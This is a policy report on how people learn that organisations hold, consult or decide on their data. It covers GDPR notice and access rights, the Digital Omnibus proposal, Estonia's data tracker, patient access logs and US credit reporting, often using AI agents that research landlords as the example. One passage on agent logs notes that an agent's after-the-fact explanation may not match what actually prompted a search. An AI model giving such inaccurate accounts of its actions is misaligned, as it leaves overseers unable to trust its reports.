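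Some of the people who objected may simply have disliked the idea of a company selling reports about them, so their objections don't prove that Bisnode harmed anyone. But the GDPR gives them a right to object, and that right is of little use to someone who has never heard of the company. An organisation might also prefer the website notice even if letters were free, because fewer people would see it and object.

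### Telling people through the media

Unlike Bisnode, which knew whom it had data on and where most of them lived, the developer of a language model often knows neither. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data through ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI had not informed the people whose data it had used for training. In April the authority set conditions for lifting the ban.

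OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining the processing and give non-users an accessible way to object. It also had to let people get false information corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible. The authority told OpenAI to run an information campaign on radio, television and the internet, and in newspapers, so that people would learn about the training without having to visit OpenAI's website. ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April, after OpenAI had made several of the changes.

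In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine for several violations, including a lack of transparency, and ordered a six-month media campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in court. The case shows what a regulator may demand, but it is weaker evidence that courts will uphold such demands.

A media campaign can reach people who would never look for a privacy policy, but they can learn from it only that their data may be in the training set. They cannot learn from a television advertisement whether a model was trained on an old forum post or a false story about them. In the rough model of how many people a notice helps, the campaign raises the share reached much more than the share able to act.

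Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet and built a search tool for police and other agencies, which can upload a picture of a stranger to find other pictures of the same person. Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All three regulators found, among other violations, that Clearview had not properly informed the people in its database. Clearview maintains that EU law does not apply to it.

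Clearview would find it difficult to contact these people individually because it often has a face and a web address but no name, so it would have to identify them first. A public notice would not help much either, because hardly anyone knows which pictures of them are online, and a person who wants to check may have to give Clearview another photograph. The regulators' main objection was that Clearview had no lawful basis for building the database. If they are right, even perfect notice would not have made the database legal.

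### Is public notice enough for AI training?

Regulators have mostly accepted that AI developers cannot write to everyone. In guidance published in February 2025, the CNIL, France's data protection authority, said that a developer using third-party sources may often rely on general information, for example on its website, when it cannot contact people directly. A developer with very many sources may describe categories of them or name the main ones. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, suggested media campaigns, email campaigns and public documentation about models as possible ways to reduce the effect on people, without prescribing any of them.

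There are strong practical reasons for this approach. A scraped web page may mention a "Maria Rossi" without enough detail to identify her among the thousands of people with that name. To notify the right one, the developer would have to build a directory linking web pages to real people and their addresses, and that directory could do more harm than the training. If every developer did this, each person might receive hundreds of nearly identical notices about old web pages and would soon stop reading them.

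The objection is that the exception becomes easier to claim as the collection grows. A consultancy that looks up 60 people has to write to them, while a company that scrapes the data of 60 million can cite the total cost and publish a web page instead. The larger company's cost per person is no higher, and is probably lower. It also chose to collect the data without keeping any means of contacting people. If the exception depends only on total effort, organisations have a reason to collect data first and claim later that notice is impractical.

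A better test would compare the cost of telling one person with what is at stake for that person. Bisnode would have to tell people under this test, because a letter is cheap and a poor business report can lose someone a contract. A developer that trained on an anonymous forum comment would not have to tell the commenter. A developer that knowingly compiled profiles of named people would struggle to justify not telling them, whatever the size of its database.

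When an organisation can only give public notice, the content of that notice matters more. Most people don't know which companies have scraped the web, but they know which forums they used and roughly when, so a list of sources and dates helps them work out whether their data might be included. A statement that the developer used "publicly available information" doesn't help with this, because it applies to everyone. The CNIL also recommends leaving a reasonable time between the notice and the training. This is useful because deleting a page from a dataset is far easier than removing its influence from a finished model.

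### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening some of these duties. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree before it becomes law. The Council has already rewritten much of it.

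| | GDPR now | Commission proposal | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice when people supply their own data | Required unless they already have the information | Also waived in simple, low-risk dealings where they can be expected to know the basics | Similar waiver, with reworded conditions |
| Notice when data come from elsewhere | Required, with four exceptions | No new exemption | No new exemption |
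| Notice of reusing people's data for research | Required before the reuse | Public notice enough if individual notice is impossible or disproportionate | Same, for reuse by the same organisation |
| Refusing an access request | If manifestly unfounded or excessive | Also if the person abuses the right for purposes other than data protection; less proof needed | Also if the organisation can demonstrate abusive intent |
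| Reporting a breach to the regulator | Within 72 hours, unless risk is unlikely | Within 96 hours, only if high risk is likely | Same as the Commission |
| Telling people about a breach | If high risk is likely | Same threshold | Same threshold, with common lists of examples |
| Where to report a breach | National regulator | Single EU entry point | National entry points |

The waiver for simple dealings concerns Article 13. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), its draft negotiating mandate from June, gives the example of a craftsman and a client. The client knows who the craftsman is and why they want the address, so a written notice adds little but paperwork. The draft applies the same reasoning to sports clubs that manage their membership, but not to employers. The waiver is for data collected directly from the person,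 as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* also makes clear, so a landlord whom a company's agent has researched would still be entitled to a notice under Article 14.

The research change is more significant in principle, because it lets organisations cite disproportionate effort as a reason not to notify people they once dealt with directly. A company that did not anticipate the research when it collected the data may no longer have their contact details. Under the Council draft, it must make reasonable efforts to get them and, if those fail, issue a public notice designed to reach as many of the people concerned as possible.

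#### Access requests

Someone who never received a notice may still learn about the data through an access request, so limits on these requests can hurt non-users even if Article 14 stays the same. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse people who abuse the right of access for purposes unrelated to data protection. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that an organisation would need only "reasonable grounds" to call a request excessive.

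Some requests are abusive. The Commission's examples include a person who tries to provoke a refusal so they can demand compensation, and one who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Small organisations can spend days answering such requests. But many honest requests also serve purposes beyond data protection. Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, likewise objects to limiting access requests to data protection purposes.

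The Commission's text would also have treated overly broad requests as excessive. This would be a particular problem for people affected by agents. A landlord who suspects that a company has researched them, but doesn't know when or where, can hardly make a narrow request.

The Council draft is better on this point. It requires the organisation to demonstrate abusive intent and adds that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. Some governments wanted the lower standard of proof back. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note from 11 June, the presidency replied that restoring it would affect people's rights, depart from recent case law and lead to more disputes. The same note lists new criteria for regulators to decide when *complaints* are excessive, which could also affect someone who takes a refused request to the regulator.

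#### Breach reports

Raising the threshold for reporting breaches to regulators would remove a check on organisations' decisions about whether to tell the people affected. Organisations have to tell them only when a breach is likely to cause high risk, so the change would not directly reduce what they are told. But at present, a regulator that receives a report of a supposedly minor breach can disagree and order the organisation to tell the people affected. Under the proposal, the organisation would record the breach internally, and the regulator might never hear of it.

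The case for the change is that reports of trivial breaches take up organisations' and regulators' time. The Council draft argues that authorities would still get the relevant information, and it keeps the duty to document every breach. Shared lists of high-risk and lower-risk breaches should make honest mistakes less frequent. But they won't help much when an organisation doesn't yet understand what an agent copied, which is when outside scrutiny would be most useful.

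The extra 24 hours are less worrying. In the agent incidents of 2026, operators often took weeks to discover what had happened, so one more day after discovery would have made little difference to most of the people affected. The presidency's earlier drafts kept the 72-hour limit because the reports would now concern serious cases, but it switched to 96 hours after several governments asked for more simplification.

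#### Data that fall outside the rules

The most far-reaching change for non-users would have been to the definition of personal data. Under the Commission's proposal, information would not count as personal data for an organisation that lacked means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if somebody else could do so. That organisation would owe no Article 14 notice. *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, by the law firm Noerr, calls this the right approach in principle. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

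The Council kept the existing definition. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had welcomed the deletion of the change. The Council draft adds separate rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. Under these rules, coded data might not identify anyone to a recipient, but it can become personal again when passed to someone who can work out who the people are.

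The Commission proposed an article confirming that developers may rely on their "legitimate interest", instead of consent, for AI training. The article included safeguards such as more transparency and an unconditional right to object. The Council removed it and put a shorter statement about legitimate interest in a recital. The presidency said the safeguards largely repeated existing duties and risked creating a special regime for AI. The ordinary right to object remains, but it is weaker because people generally have to give reasons based on their own situation, and the developer can sometimes override the objection. People can use either right only if they find out about the training.

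#### Where the proposal stands

Businesses and rights groups have both criticised the negotiations. In June, FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an industry statement, urged the Council not to put speed ahead of competitiveness. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that a planned agreement was then postponed after a German-led group of governments asked for more time. Many governments, like the proposal's civil society critics, also complained that the Commission had not assessed its likely effects before publishing it.

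The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against. Parliament has not yet settled its position. A draft report from two parliamentary committees largely preserved the safeguards on people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's negotiations paused because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split.

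Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and the two institutions cannot start negotiating a final text until it does. EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026. For now, organisations must still meet the GDPR's duties, including the 72-hour limit for reporting breaches.

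## Can people look up who has used their records?

In the EU, people can ask an organisation what data it holds about them, why it uses that data and who has received it. In Estonia and the Nordic countries, people can also see who has looked at some of their government or medical records. Both give much more detail than an ordinary privacy notice, but only to people who think to check.

### What an access request gets

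Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to ask an organisation whether it uses data about them. If it does, they can get a copy of the data and learn why the organisation uses it, who receives it and how long the organisation plans to keep it. If the data came from a source other than the person, the organisation must share whatever it knows about that source. It must also explain the person's other rights, such as correction and deletion, and give meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

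The organisation has one month to answer, plus two more if the request is complex or the person has made many requests. The first copy is free. The organisation may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is asking, since an impostor could use a request to get someone else's data.

If a relocation company's agent has researched the landlord, an access request to the company should reveal the court story about someone else with the same name, and the landlord could then have the mistake corrected. If a renter used a personal agent instead, a request to the renter or to the company that provides the agent could fail for the same reasons that they may not have to notify the landlord.

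### Which outsiders received the data

In January 2019 a man identified in court papers as RW asked Österreichische Post, Austria's main postal company, who it had shared his data with. The company replied that it offered data to trading partners for marketing, and referred him to a website. After he sued, it listed the kinds of customers that had received his data, including mail-order advertisers, charities and political parties, but named none of them.

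Article 15 of the GDPR mentions "recipients or categories of recipient", and two Austrian courts thought this let the company choose which to disclose. Austria's Supreme Court worried that almost no company would then name anyone, so it referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in *RW v Österreichische Post AG* (2023) that the choice belongs to the person asking. A company can give categories instead of names only if it cannot identify the recipients, for example because it doesn't know them yet, or if it shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

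People need the recipients' names to get a mistake corrected everywhere. If the relocation company has sent the wrong court story to three clients, those clients will still have it after the company deletes its own copy. The GDPR requires the company to pass corrections on to each recipient unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but the landlord can't check that it has done so without knowing who the recipients are.

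An access request can therefore reveal more than the notice an organisation sends unprompted, which may list only categories of recipient.

### When and why staff looked

J.M. was an employee and a customer of Pankki S, a Finnish bank. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had opened his customer file several times at the end of 2013. He no longer worked there when he asked the bank, on 29 May 2018, who had opened the file, when and why. The GDPR had begun to apply four days earlier.

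The bank refused to name the employees but explained why it had checked J.M.'s records. Someone with J.M.'s surname owed money to one of his clients, and the bank wanted to know whether the debtor was J.M., which could have created a conflict of interest. The bank cleared him. Like the landlord, J.M. was checked because he shared a name with someone else.

In *Pankki S* (2023), the CJEU granted part of a man's request for information about who had consulted his data. It held that consulting data counts as processing them, so he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations. The court noted that a log also shows how often and how intensively staff used a file, which helps the person judge whether the stated purpose is the real one.

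The CJEU held that a person can get the employees' names only if the names are essential for exercising that person's rights, and that the employees' own rights must be taken into account. Staff who follow their employer's instructions are not "recipients", and a log that identifies them contains their personal data too. J.M. doubted the bank's explanation but did not argue that his colleagues had acted without instructions. The court pointed out that he could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the information it needs from the bank.

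This reasoning is more favorable to someone who suspects snooping. An employee who opens an ex-partner's file out of curiosity is not following instructions, and the ex-partner may need a name to take legal action. But the ex-partner would probably have to give some reason for the suspicion, which is difficult without seeing the log.

The ruling affected practice outside Finland. Denmark's data protection agency had regarded logs as a security feature not covered by the right of access, according to Mondaq's *Insight into personal data processing includes log files*. The ruling also covers consultations from before the GDPR applied, if the request came afterwards. However, the GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping logs, so an organisation may have deleted them by the time someone asks.

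### How an automated decision worked

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria used an automated system to assess her credit and rated it too weak. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was good.

The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires a company in this position to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. The company could, for example, say how far different data would have changed the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, the CJEU held, because neither is concise and intelligible. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had told the customer.

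If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The court ruled out blanket exclusions like the one in an Austrian law, which generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret.

A landlord whose listings an automated scoring system removes could probably use this right to an explanation. If an agent merely searched the landlord's name, the landlord could not use it, but could still ask when and why the company consulted the data. The court did not accept a list of every step as an explanation. This helps people affected by agents, because a company could otherwise send them an agent's full log, which may run to hundreds of lines.

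### When an organisation can refuse

A man in Austria signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany, and sent the company an access request 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he regularly subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He demanded at least €1,000 in compensation for the refusal.

The CJEU's *A request for access to one’s own personal data may be considered* (2026) explains that even a first request can be excessive. The organisation must show that the person made it to create a claim for compensation, rather than to check how the organisation used the data. Publicly available information about many similar requests and claims can help prove this. People can get compensation for a wrongful refusal, but they must show actual damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was the determining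 cause of that damage. The German court still had to apply these rules to the optician's case.

The ruling poses little risk to most non-users. Among other circumstances, the CJEU considers whether the person supplied the data without having to, and a landlord researched by an agent did not supply the data at all. Abusive intent also matters under the ruling, much as it does under the Council's draft of the Digital Omnibus. But personal agents could make it easy to send hundreds of requests in an afternoon, so organisations may soon invoke the ruling more often, including against people with honest reasons for asking.

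### Estonia's data tracker

An access request goes to one organisation at a time, but Estonia's data tracker, a subject-visible log, brings together entries from several government databases. Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* describes how people log in to the state portal or its app to see who accessed their data, when and for what purpose. The Information System Authority's *Data tracker* explains that each database owner builds its own connection, following a common specification, so the portal can display all entries in the same way.

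Estonia's data tracker has been available since 2017 but covers only 22 databases because agencies join voluntarily, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026). In November 2026 the government approved a bill to extend it to about 300, including police and security service databases. Parliament has yet to pass it. A July draft would let people see queries from the past three years, unless the law governing a database set a shorter period. The tracker does not show what private companies do with people's data, except when they help provide a public service.

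Liisa Pakosta, the justice minister, said the tracker had helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. Maarja Kirss of Estonia's Data Protection Inspectorate told Plantera that the classic example is a doctor who opens a neighbour's medical record. Fines are typically no more than €100, and Kirss thinks knowing that the system records every access deters people more than the fine. This is plausible, since a doctor also has a reputation to lose, but it is an official's judgement rather than a measured effect.

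The tracker has also exposed faulty software. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* describes unlawful queries that institutions' systems had been making automatically. People checking their logs might see that a doctor had accessed their data even though they had not had an appointment for some time. The log would correctly show that data had moved, but the patient could suspect a doctor who had never looked at the data.

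#### Making agencies join

Estonia can force agencies to connect to the tracker by cutting off their access to data. It has used this power with the enforcement register, through which officials can query people's bank accounts. Via Baltica's *Estonia* describes an earlier scandal over officials' unauthorised queries, which led to a ministry audit and a joint meeting of three parliamentary committees. The remedy, set out in a document from Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, is that anyone using the register must connect their systems to the tracker.

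The tax board and bailiffs met the deadline of 1 October 2026. The police and the Internal Security Service did not finish their software in time, so the justice ministry suspended their access, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). The head of the security service asked for access to be restored, arguing that the law does not require the tracker for security work or for background checks for access to state secrets. He added that the service had made no queries through the register in criminal cases since the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *Kapo seeks restored access to enforcement register* (2026).

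Such restrictions can hinder investigations. The Money Laundering Data Bureau lost its access to the register in an earlier dispute. Daily Baltic's *Money Laundering Data Bureau seeks powers back from parliament* (2026) reports its head as saying that if fraudsters moved money from a Finnish association to an Estonian account, the bureau could not tell Finland where the money had gone. However, after nine years of voluntary participation, the tracker covered only 22 databases, and agencies with the most sensitive powers have the least reason to volunteer, so cutting off the police because their software is late may be less excessive than it seems.

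#### Hiding entries during an investigation

Suspects should not be able to track a police investigation by checking who has used their records. *When Police Searches Stay Hidden* (Teige, 2026) reports that the Estonian bill would let authorities temporarily withhold entries that could compromise criminal proceedings or national security. Pakosta said that people would be notified of surveillance after the proceedings ended.

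This delayed notice works only if someone eventually releases the entry, and an investigator who has closed a case has little reason to remember to. It would be safer to set a date for each hidden entry to appear automatically, unless an official renews the delay and records why.

### Patient logs in the Nordic countries

The Nordic countries let patients see who has used their health records, but they differ on whether to name staff. Norway's national health portal shows patients, by name, who has opened their summary care record. Swedish law entitles patients to learn which care unit opened their record and when. Finland's national portal lists the organisations that have used a patient's data, and patients can request a more detailed log from the care provider, normally for the past two years.

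In the 1990s, a Finnish nurse with HIV came to suspect that colleagues at the public hospital where she worked and received treatment had read her records. The hospital's system logged only the five most recent times a file was consulted. It recorded the unit but not the person, and deleted even that once the file returned to the archive. The nurse therefore could not prove her suspicion, and she lost her case in the Finnish courts. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights held, in *I v Finland*, that Finland had violated her right to private life by failing to protect her records from unauthorised access.

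### What American patients can see

American patients can see much less. Under the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the main federal rule on health privacy, they can ask for an "accounting of disclosures" covering the past six years. It shows when a hospital or other provider disclosed their information, to whom and why. But it leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and the running of health services, which are most of the total. It also leaves out disclosures that the patient authorised. Because it covers disclosures to outsiders, it does not list the staff who open a record inside the hospital, so a patient worried about a neighbour who works there could not use it to find out whether the neighbour had looked.

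Congress decided in 2009 that the accounting should include disclosures for treatment, payment and operations made through electronic records. In 2011 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed going further by letting patients request an "access report" listing everyone who had viewed their electronic records in the past three years, including hospital employees, with names where available.

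Hospitals objected that their records were spread over many systems, with security logs that patients could not easily read. A short stay can involve dozens of staff and produce a very long report. The hospitals also worried about employees' privacy and safety, and pointed out that very few patients had ever requested the existing accounting.

Supporters replied that federal security rules already required hospitals to record activity in their systems. The low number of requests is also weak evidence, because the existing report omits what many patients would want to know. The technical objection was stronger, because an American hospital would have had to assemble each report from its own mix of software. Norway and Estonia show that readable logs are possible, but both built national portals. The department never adopted the proposal and said in 2018 that it intended to withdraw it.

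Hospitals could instead review their own logs for suspicious activity, which spares patients the work but can miss things. *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records* (Teige, 2026) reports that an officer in Estonia obtained an ambulance crew's notes while checking a gun licence, and the police force's own review did not catch it. A patient might have recognised at once that the police had no reason to have those notes.

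### Should logs name employees?

Patients can recognise names that mean nothing to an auditor, such as that of an ex-husband's new partner. This makes logs that name staff better at catching snooping, and probably better at deterring it. But most of the people in a log were doing their jobs. A nurse on a psychiatric ward may have good reason not to want every patient to know their full name, and staff who fear complaints may hesitate to open a record they need.

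The CJEU's default, which gives patients the dates and purposes of access but not names, is a reasonable compromise when the log also shows which unit opened the record. A patient who has never visited the eye clinic can spot its entry and complain, and the hospital can then find out who was responsible. The compromise fails when the snooper works in a unit that is treating the patient, because the entry looks normal. In that case, patients could ask whether a particular person, such as a former partner, appears in the log. A yes-or-no answer would show whether that person had opened the record without naming anyone else, although hospitals would need to limit how many names a patient could ask about.

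Some people who look at records need more protection than employees do. *Estonia Misses EU Deadline on Company Ownership* (Teige, 2026) reports that under planned Estonian rules, company owners could learn that a journalist had checked their records, but not which journalist. Even knowing that a journalist had looked could warn an owner that a story is coming, and in a small country the owner may be able to guess who is writing it.

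### Logging an agent's lookups

When a company's agent consults data about a landlord, the landlord can already ask for the dates and purposes under *Pankki S*. To be useful, the log entry would need more than this. For a search by a relocation company, it might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 4 May, 14:10 to 14:12 |
| Organisation responsible | The relocation company, with a contact address |
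| Who or what looked | AI agent, at an employee's request |
| Purpose | Check the landlord before a viewing |
| Data consulted | Property record and two news stories |
| What happened to the data | Summary sent to one client, then kept for 30 days |
| Action identifier | A number to quote in a question or complaint |

The company should record the purpose of a search before it happens. Pankki S could ask its staff afterwards why they had opened J.M.'s file. An agent can also give a reason afterwards, but that reason may not match what prompted the search. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the same system may both take an action and write the explanation used to justify it. The employee's original instruction is better evidence of the purpose than the agent's later explanation.

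Agents also produce far more log entries than people do. An employee checking a landlord might open one record, while an agent might try several spellings of the name, search different databases and reopen pages that failed to load. If an agent makes six lookups for each landlord, a client's request to compare 40 flats with different landlords produces 240 lookups. In one week, 50 agents might check the landlord of a popular flat, adding 300 entries to the log.

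Grouping the lookups by task would reduce the landlord's 300 entries to 50. The landlord would see one line per task, with an action identifier that an investigator could use to find all six lookups behind it.

Grouping would also prevent some false alarms. A human employee who opens the same file 20 times in a month may have an unhealthy interest in it, but an agent may open a file 20 times in a minute because of a poor connection. The *Pankki S* reasoning about frequency and intensity therefore works less well for agents unless the log distinguishes new searches from repeated attempts.

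A log like this is easiest to build for databases that require a login. The owner of a medical or property database could follow Estonia's example and refuse access to agents whose operators don't supply the necessary details. No one controls access to the open web in the same way. A news publisher may know that software opened a story, but not whom the software was researching, so only the operator or the developer can provide a useful record.

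### People have to suspect something first

J.M. already knew that colleagues had opened his file when he asked for the details, and the Finnish nurse already suspected that her colleagues had opened hers. Someone who suspects nothing has little reason to send an access request and would not know where to send it. If a company has ignored its duty to tell the landlord about a search, the landlord's right to ask that company for the data is little use in practice.

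The data tracker partly solves this problem because people can check many agencies without guessing which one to ask, but they still need a reason to log in. The Information System Authority describes the tracker's benefits but does not say how many people use it, so the cases it has exposed do not show what share of misuse goes unnoticed.

Even if few people look, a log can catch someone who misuses many records. Suppose that each affected person has a 1% chance of checking the log, recognising the problem and reporting it, independently of the others. If someone misuses *n* records, the chance of at least one report is:

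1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person whose record is wrongly consulted independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 10% for 10 people and 63% for 100. A faulty agent that wrongly consults 1,000 people's records would almost certainly prompt a report, although someone would still have to investigate it properly.

Logs that let people see who has opened their records are therefore better suited to catching widespread errors than a single case of someone opening a record out of curiosity. Some personal snooping is more likely to be caught than the calculation suggests, since a person going through a bitter divorce is more likely than average to check who has opened their file. But the calculation overestimates the chance of detection when an agent's errors are hard to recognise, because each person affected is then unlikely to report them.

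Database owners could raise these chances by sending alerts about entries that look out of place, such as a lookup by a clinic where the patient has never had an appointment. People would soon ignore the alerts if they got one for every entry, particularly if agents were producing hundreds of entries.

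## What does credit reporting show about notice of checks and decisions?

Since 1970, American law has required companies to tell people when a credit or background report counts against them. A lender, employer or landlord that turns someone down because of such a report must name the company that supplied it, and the person can then have mistakes corrected. People get the notice when they have just been turned down, so they have a reason to read it. But the duty applies only if a "consumer reporting agency" compiled the report, and a federal court in California is considering whether the maker of an AI hiring tool is one.

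### What the law covers

The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates "consumer reporting agencies", companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. The best known are Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which record how people repay their debts. Others check criminal records for employers or past evictions for landlords. A report can fall under the Act even if it contains nothing about money, because the Act's definition of a consumer report includes information about character, reputation and way of life.

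Congress was worried about such reports from the start. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill, he described a company whose files on 45 million people covered drinking, marital quarrels and adultery, and relied largely on what neighbours said. The complaint in the California case, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), recounts this history and cites a Senate report's argument that people can't give their side if they don't know a report caused their rejection.

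Under the Act, an agency may supply a report only for listed purposes, such as deciding on a loan, a job or an insurance policy. The agency must also take reasonable steps to check who the buyer is and why they want the report.

### From a background check to a correction

Suppose someone applies for a warehouse job, and the background-check company confuses them with a person of the same name who has a theft conviction. The applicant should be notified at each stage.

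| Stage | What the applicant receives | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The employer wants a background report | A written disclosure and a request for permission | Refuse, though this may end the application |
| The report will involve interviews about the applicant | A notice within three days of the employer's order | Ask what the investigation covers |
| The employer is inclined to say no | A copy of the report and a statement of rights | Tell the employer about the mistake |
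| The employer says no | An adverse action notice naming the agency | Get a free copy of the file within 60 days and dispute it |
| The agency investigates the dispute | The result, usually within about 30 days | Add a statement, or have the agency send corrections to recent recipients |

The disclosure before the check has to stand out. The U.S. Code requires a document "that consists solely of the disclosure", so an employer can't include it in an application form. The employer also needs written permission, so this step is a form of consent, although few people who want the job will feel free to refuse.

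The notice about interviews applies to "investigative" reports. Mastercard's summary of the Act for companies that use reports defines these as reports that use personal interviews to gather information about a person's character or way of life. An AI agent that phoned the applicant's former colleagues might therefore trigger this notice, while one that read their posts online would not, even if it learned just as much.

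For the warehouse applicant, the most useful document is the copy of the report that arrives before the decision. They would see at once that the conviction belongs to someone else, and the job would still be open. The law does not say how long the employer must wait after sending it. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) describes the requirement as a "reasonable period", and many employers allow about five working days. An agency's investigation can take 30 days or more, so the applicant may win the dispute after someone else has started the job. The employer doesn't have to wait for the result or reconsider the applicant if the report is corrected.

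In a dispute, the agency must correct or delete anything that it finds to be inaccurate or cannot verify. This helps the applicant, because it would be difficult for them to prove that they have never stolen anything, and they don't have to.

People who apply for a loan or a flat have less protection, because the lender or landlord can refuse them first and notify them afterwards. According to WFQA's *Obligations of Users*, the adverse action notice must give the agency's name, address and telephone number and explain people's rights to get a free copy of their file and to dispute it. It must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. This keeps people from arguing with the wrong company, but they may still not know which item in the agency's data mattered. Another federal law requires lenders to give their main reasons for refusing credit or tell applicants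 how to get them.

The Act's notice rules are weaker when information does not come from a reporting agency. If a lender refuses someone personal credit because of information from another third party, it must tell them that they can ask what kind of information it was. The Act has no equivalent rule for flats or jobs, so a landlord whose own AI agent searches the web for information about applicants would generally not have to notify someone rejected because of an old news story.

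#### A name on a terrorist list

The steps in the table don't always work as intended. In 2011, a California dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his TransUnion credit report flagged his name as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and other criminals. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names.

When Ramirez asked for his file, TransUnion sent him a copy that did not mention the alert. It then sent a separate letter about the alert that left out his right to dispute it. He had learned of the problem only because the salesperson told him. He cancelled a family holiday in Mexico and consulted a lawyer.

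Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of them had suffered the kind of harm needed to sue over the inaccurate alerts, because TransUnion had sent their alerts to other businesses during the period at issue. The other 6,332 people's alerts had not left TransUnion in that period. The ruling limits how far American courts will help someone who finds an error before anyone has used it against them.

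### Who can see a credit inquiry?

People who request their credit file can also see who has checked it. The agency must list everyone who obtained a report on them for employment in the past two years, or for most other purposes in the past year.

The industry divides these entries into "hard" and "soft" inquiries. A hard inquiry usually appears when someone applies for credit and the lender checks their file. Other lenders can see it, and it may lower the person's credit score slightly, because people who apply for many loans at once are more likely to have trouble repaying. Soft inquiries include most employment checks, reviews by existing lenders, searches for people to send credit offers to, and people's checks of their own files. Generally, only the person whose file it is can see soft inquiries, and they don't affect the score.

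An unfamiliar hard inquiry can be the first sign of identity theft, since a thief may have applied for a loan in someone else's name. Soft inquiries let people see which companies have looked at their data, but other companies can't see them.

A log of AI agents' lookups should work like a soft inquiry and be hidden from other operators, who could otherwise draw conclusions about the person from the lookups alone. If a tenant used a personal agent to apply for 40 flats in an afternoon, the log might show searches by 40 landlords, and the tenant might look like someone whom 39 of them had turned down.

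### Alerts and freezes

Many people get alerts about their credit file from a commercial app or monitoring service. These may report a new account or a hard inquiry within a day or so, whereas people have to check the statutory log themselves. Alerts may come free from a bank or for a monthly fee from a monitoring company. The provider decides which events to report, and an alert gives the person no new legal rights.

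A fraud alert is a message to lenders rather than to the person it protects. Someone who fears identity theft can place one in their file for a year, or for seven years if they have already been a victim and have filed a report. A lender that sees the alert must take reasonable steps to confirm who is applying. The person needs to contact only one of the three large agencies, which must pass the alert to the other two.

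A credit freeze stops an agency from releasing a person's credit file to most new lenders until the person lifts it. Freezes have been free in the United States since 2018, but people have to arrange one with each agency. A freeze notifies no one, but it protects against fraudulent new loans better than any alert because it does not rely on the person reading a message in time. It would not help the warehouse applicant, because the federal freeze does not cover employment or tenant checks.

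### Do the notices lead to corrections?

The best evidence on corrections comes from a 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) study of credit report accuracy. In the study, 1,001 people reviewed their reports from the three large agencies with a trained assistant's help, and the researchers encouraged those who found errors to dispute them.

Of these people, 262 identified at least one potential error that could matter to a lender. An agency changed at least one report for 206 of them, and 129 saw their credit score change. The score rose enough to move 52 people, about 5% of the whole group, into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper car loan.

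About 26% of people found a possible error in their credit reports, a slightly higher share than that of patients who reported a mistake in their medical notes. But only a small share of people benefit, because most have nothing to correct and many corrections make no practical difference.

The FTC's results probably make the dispute procedure look more effective than it is, because participants had an expert to help them read their reports. They also don't measure the effect of adverse action notices, since the researchers recruited people whether or not anyone had turned them down. Measuring that effect would require comparing people who received a notice with similar people who were turned down without one. Adverse action notices might be more effective per letter than general invitations to check one's file, because people a lender has just refused are more likely to have a serious error.

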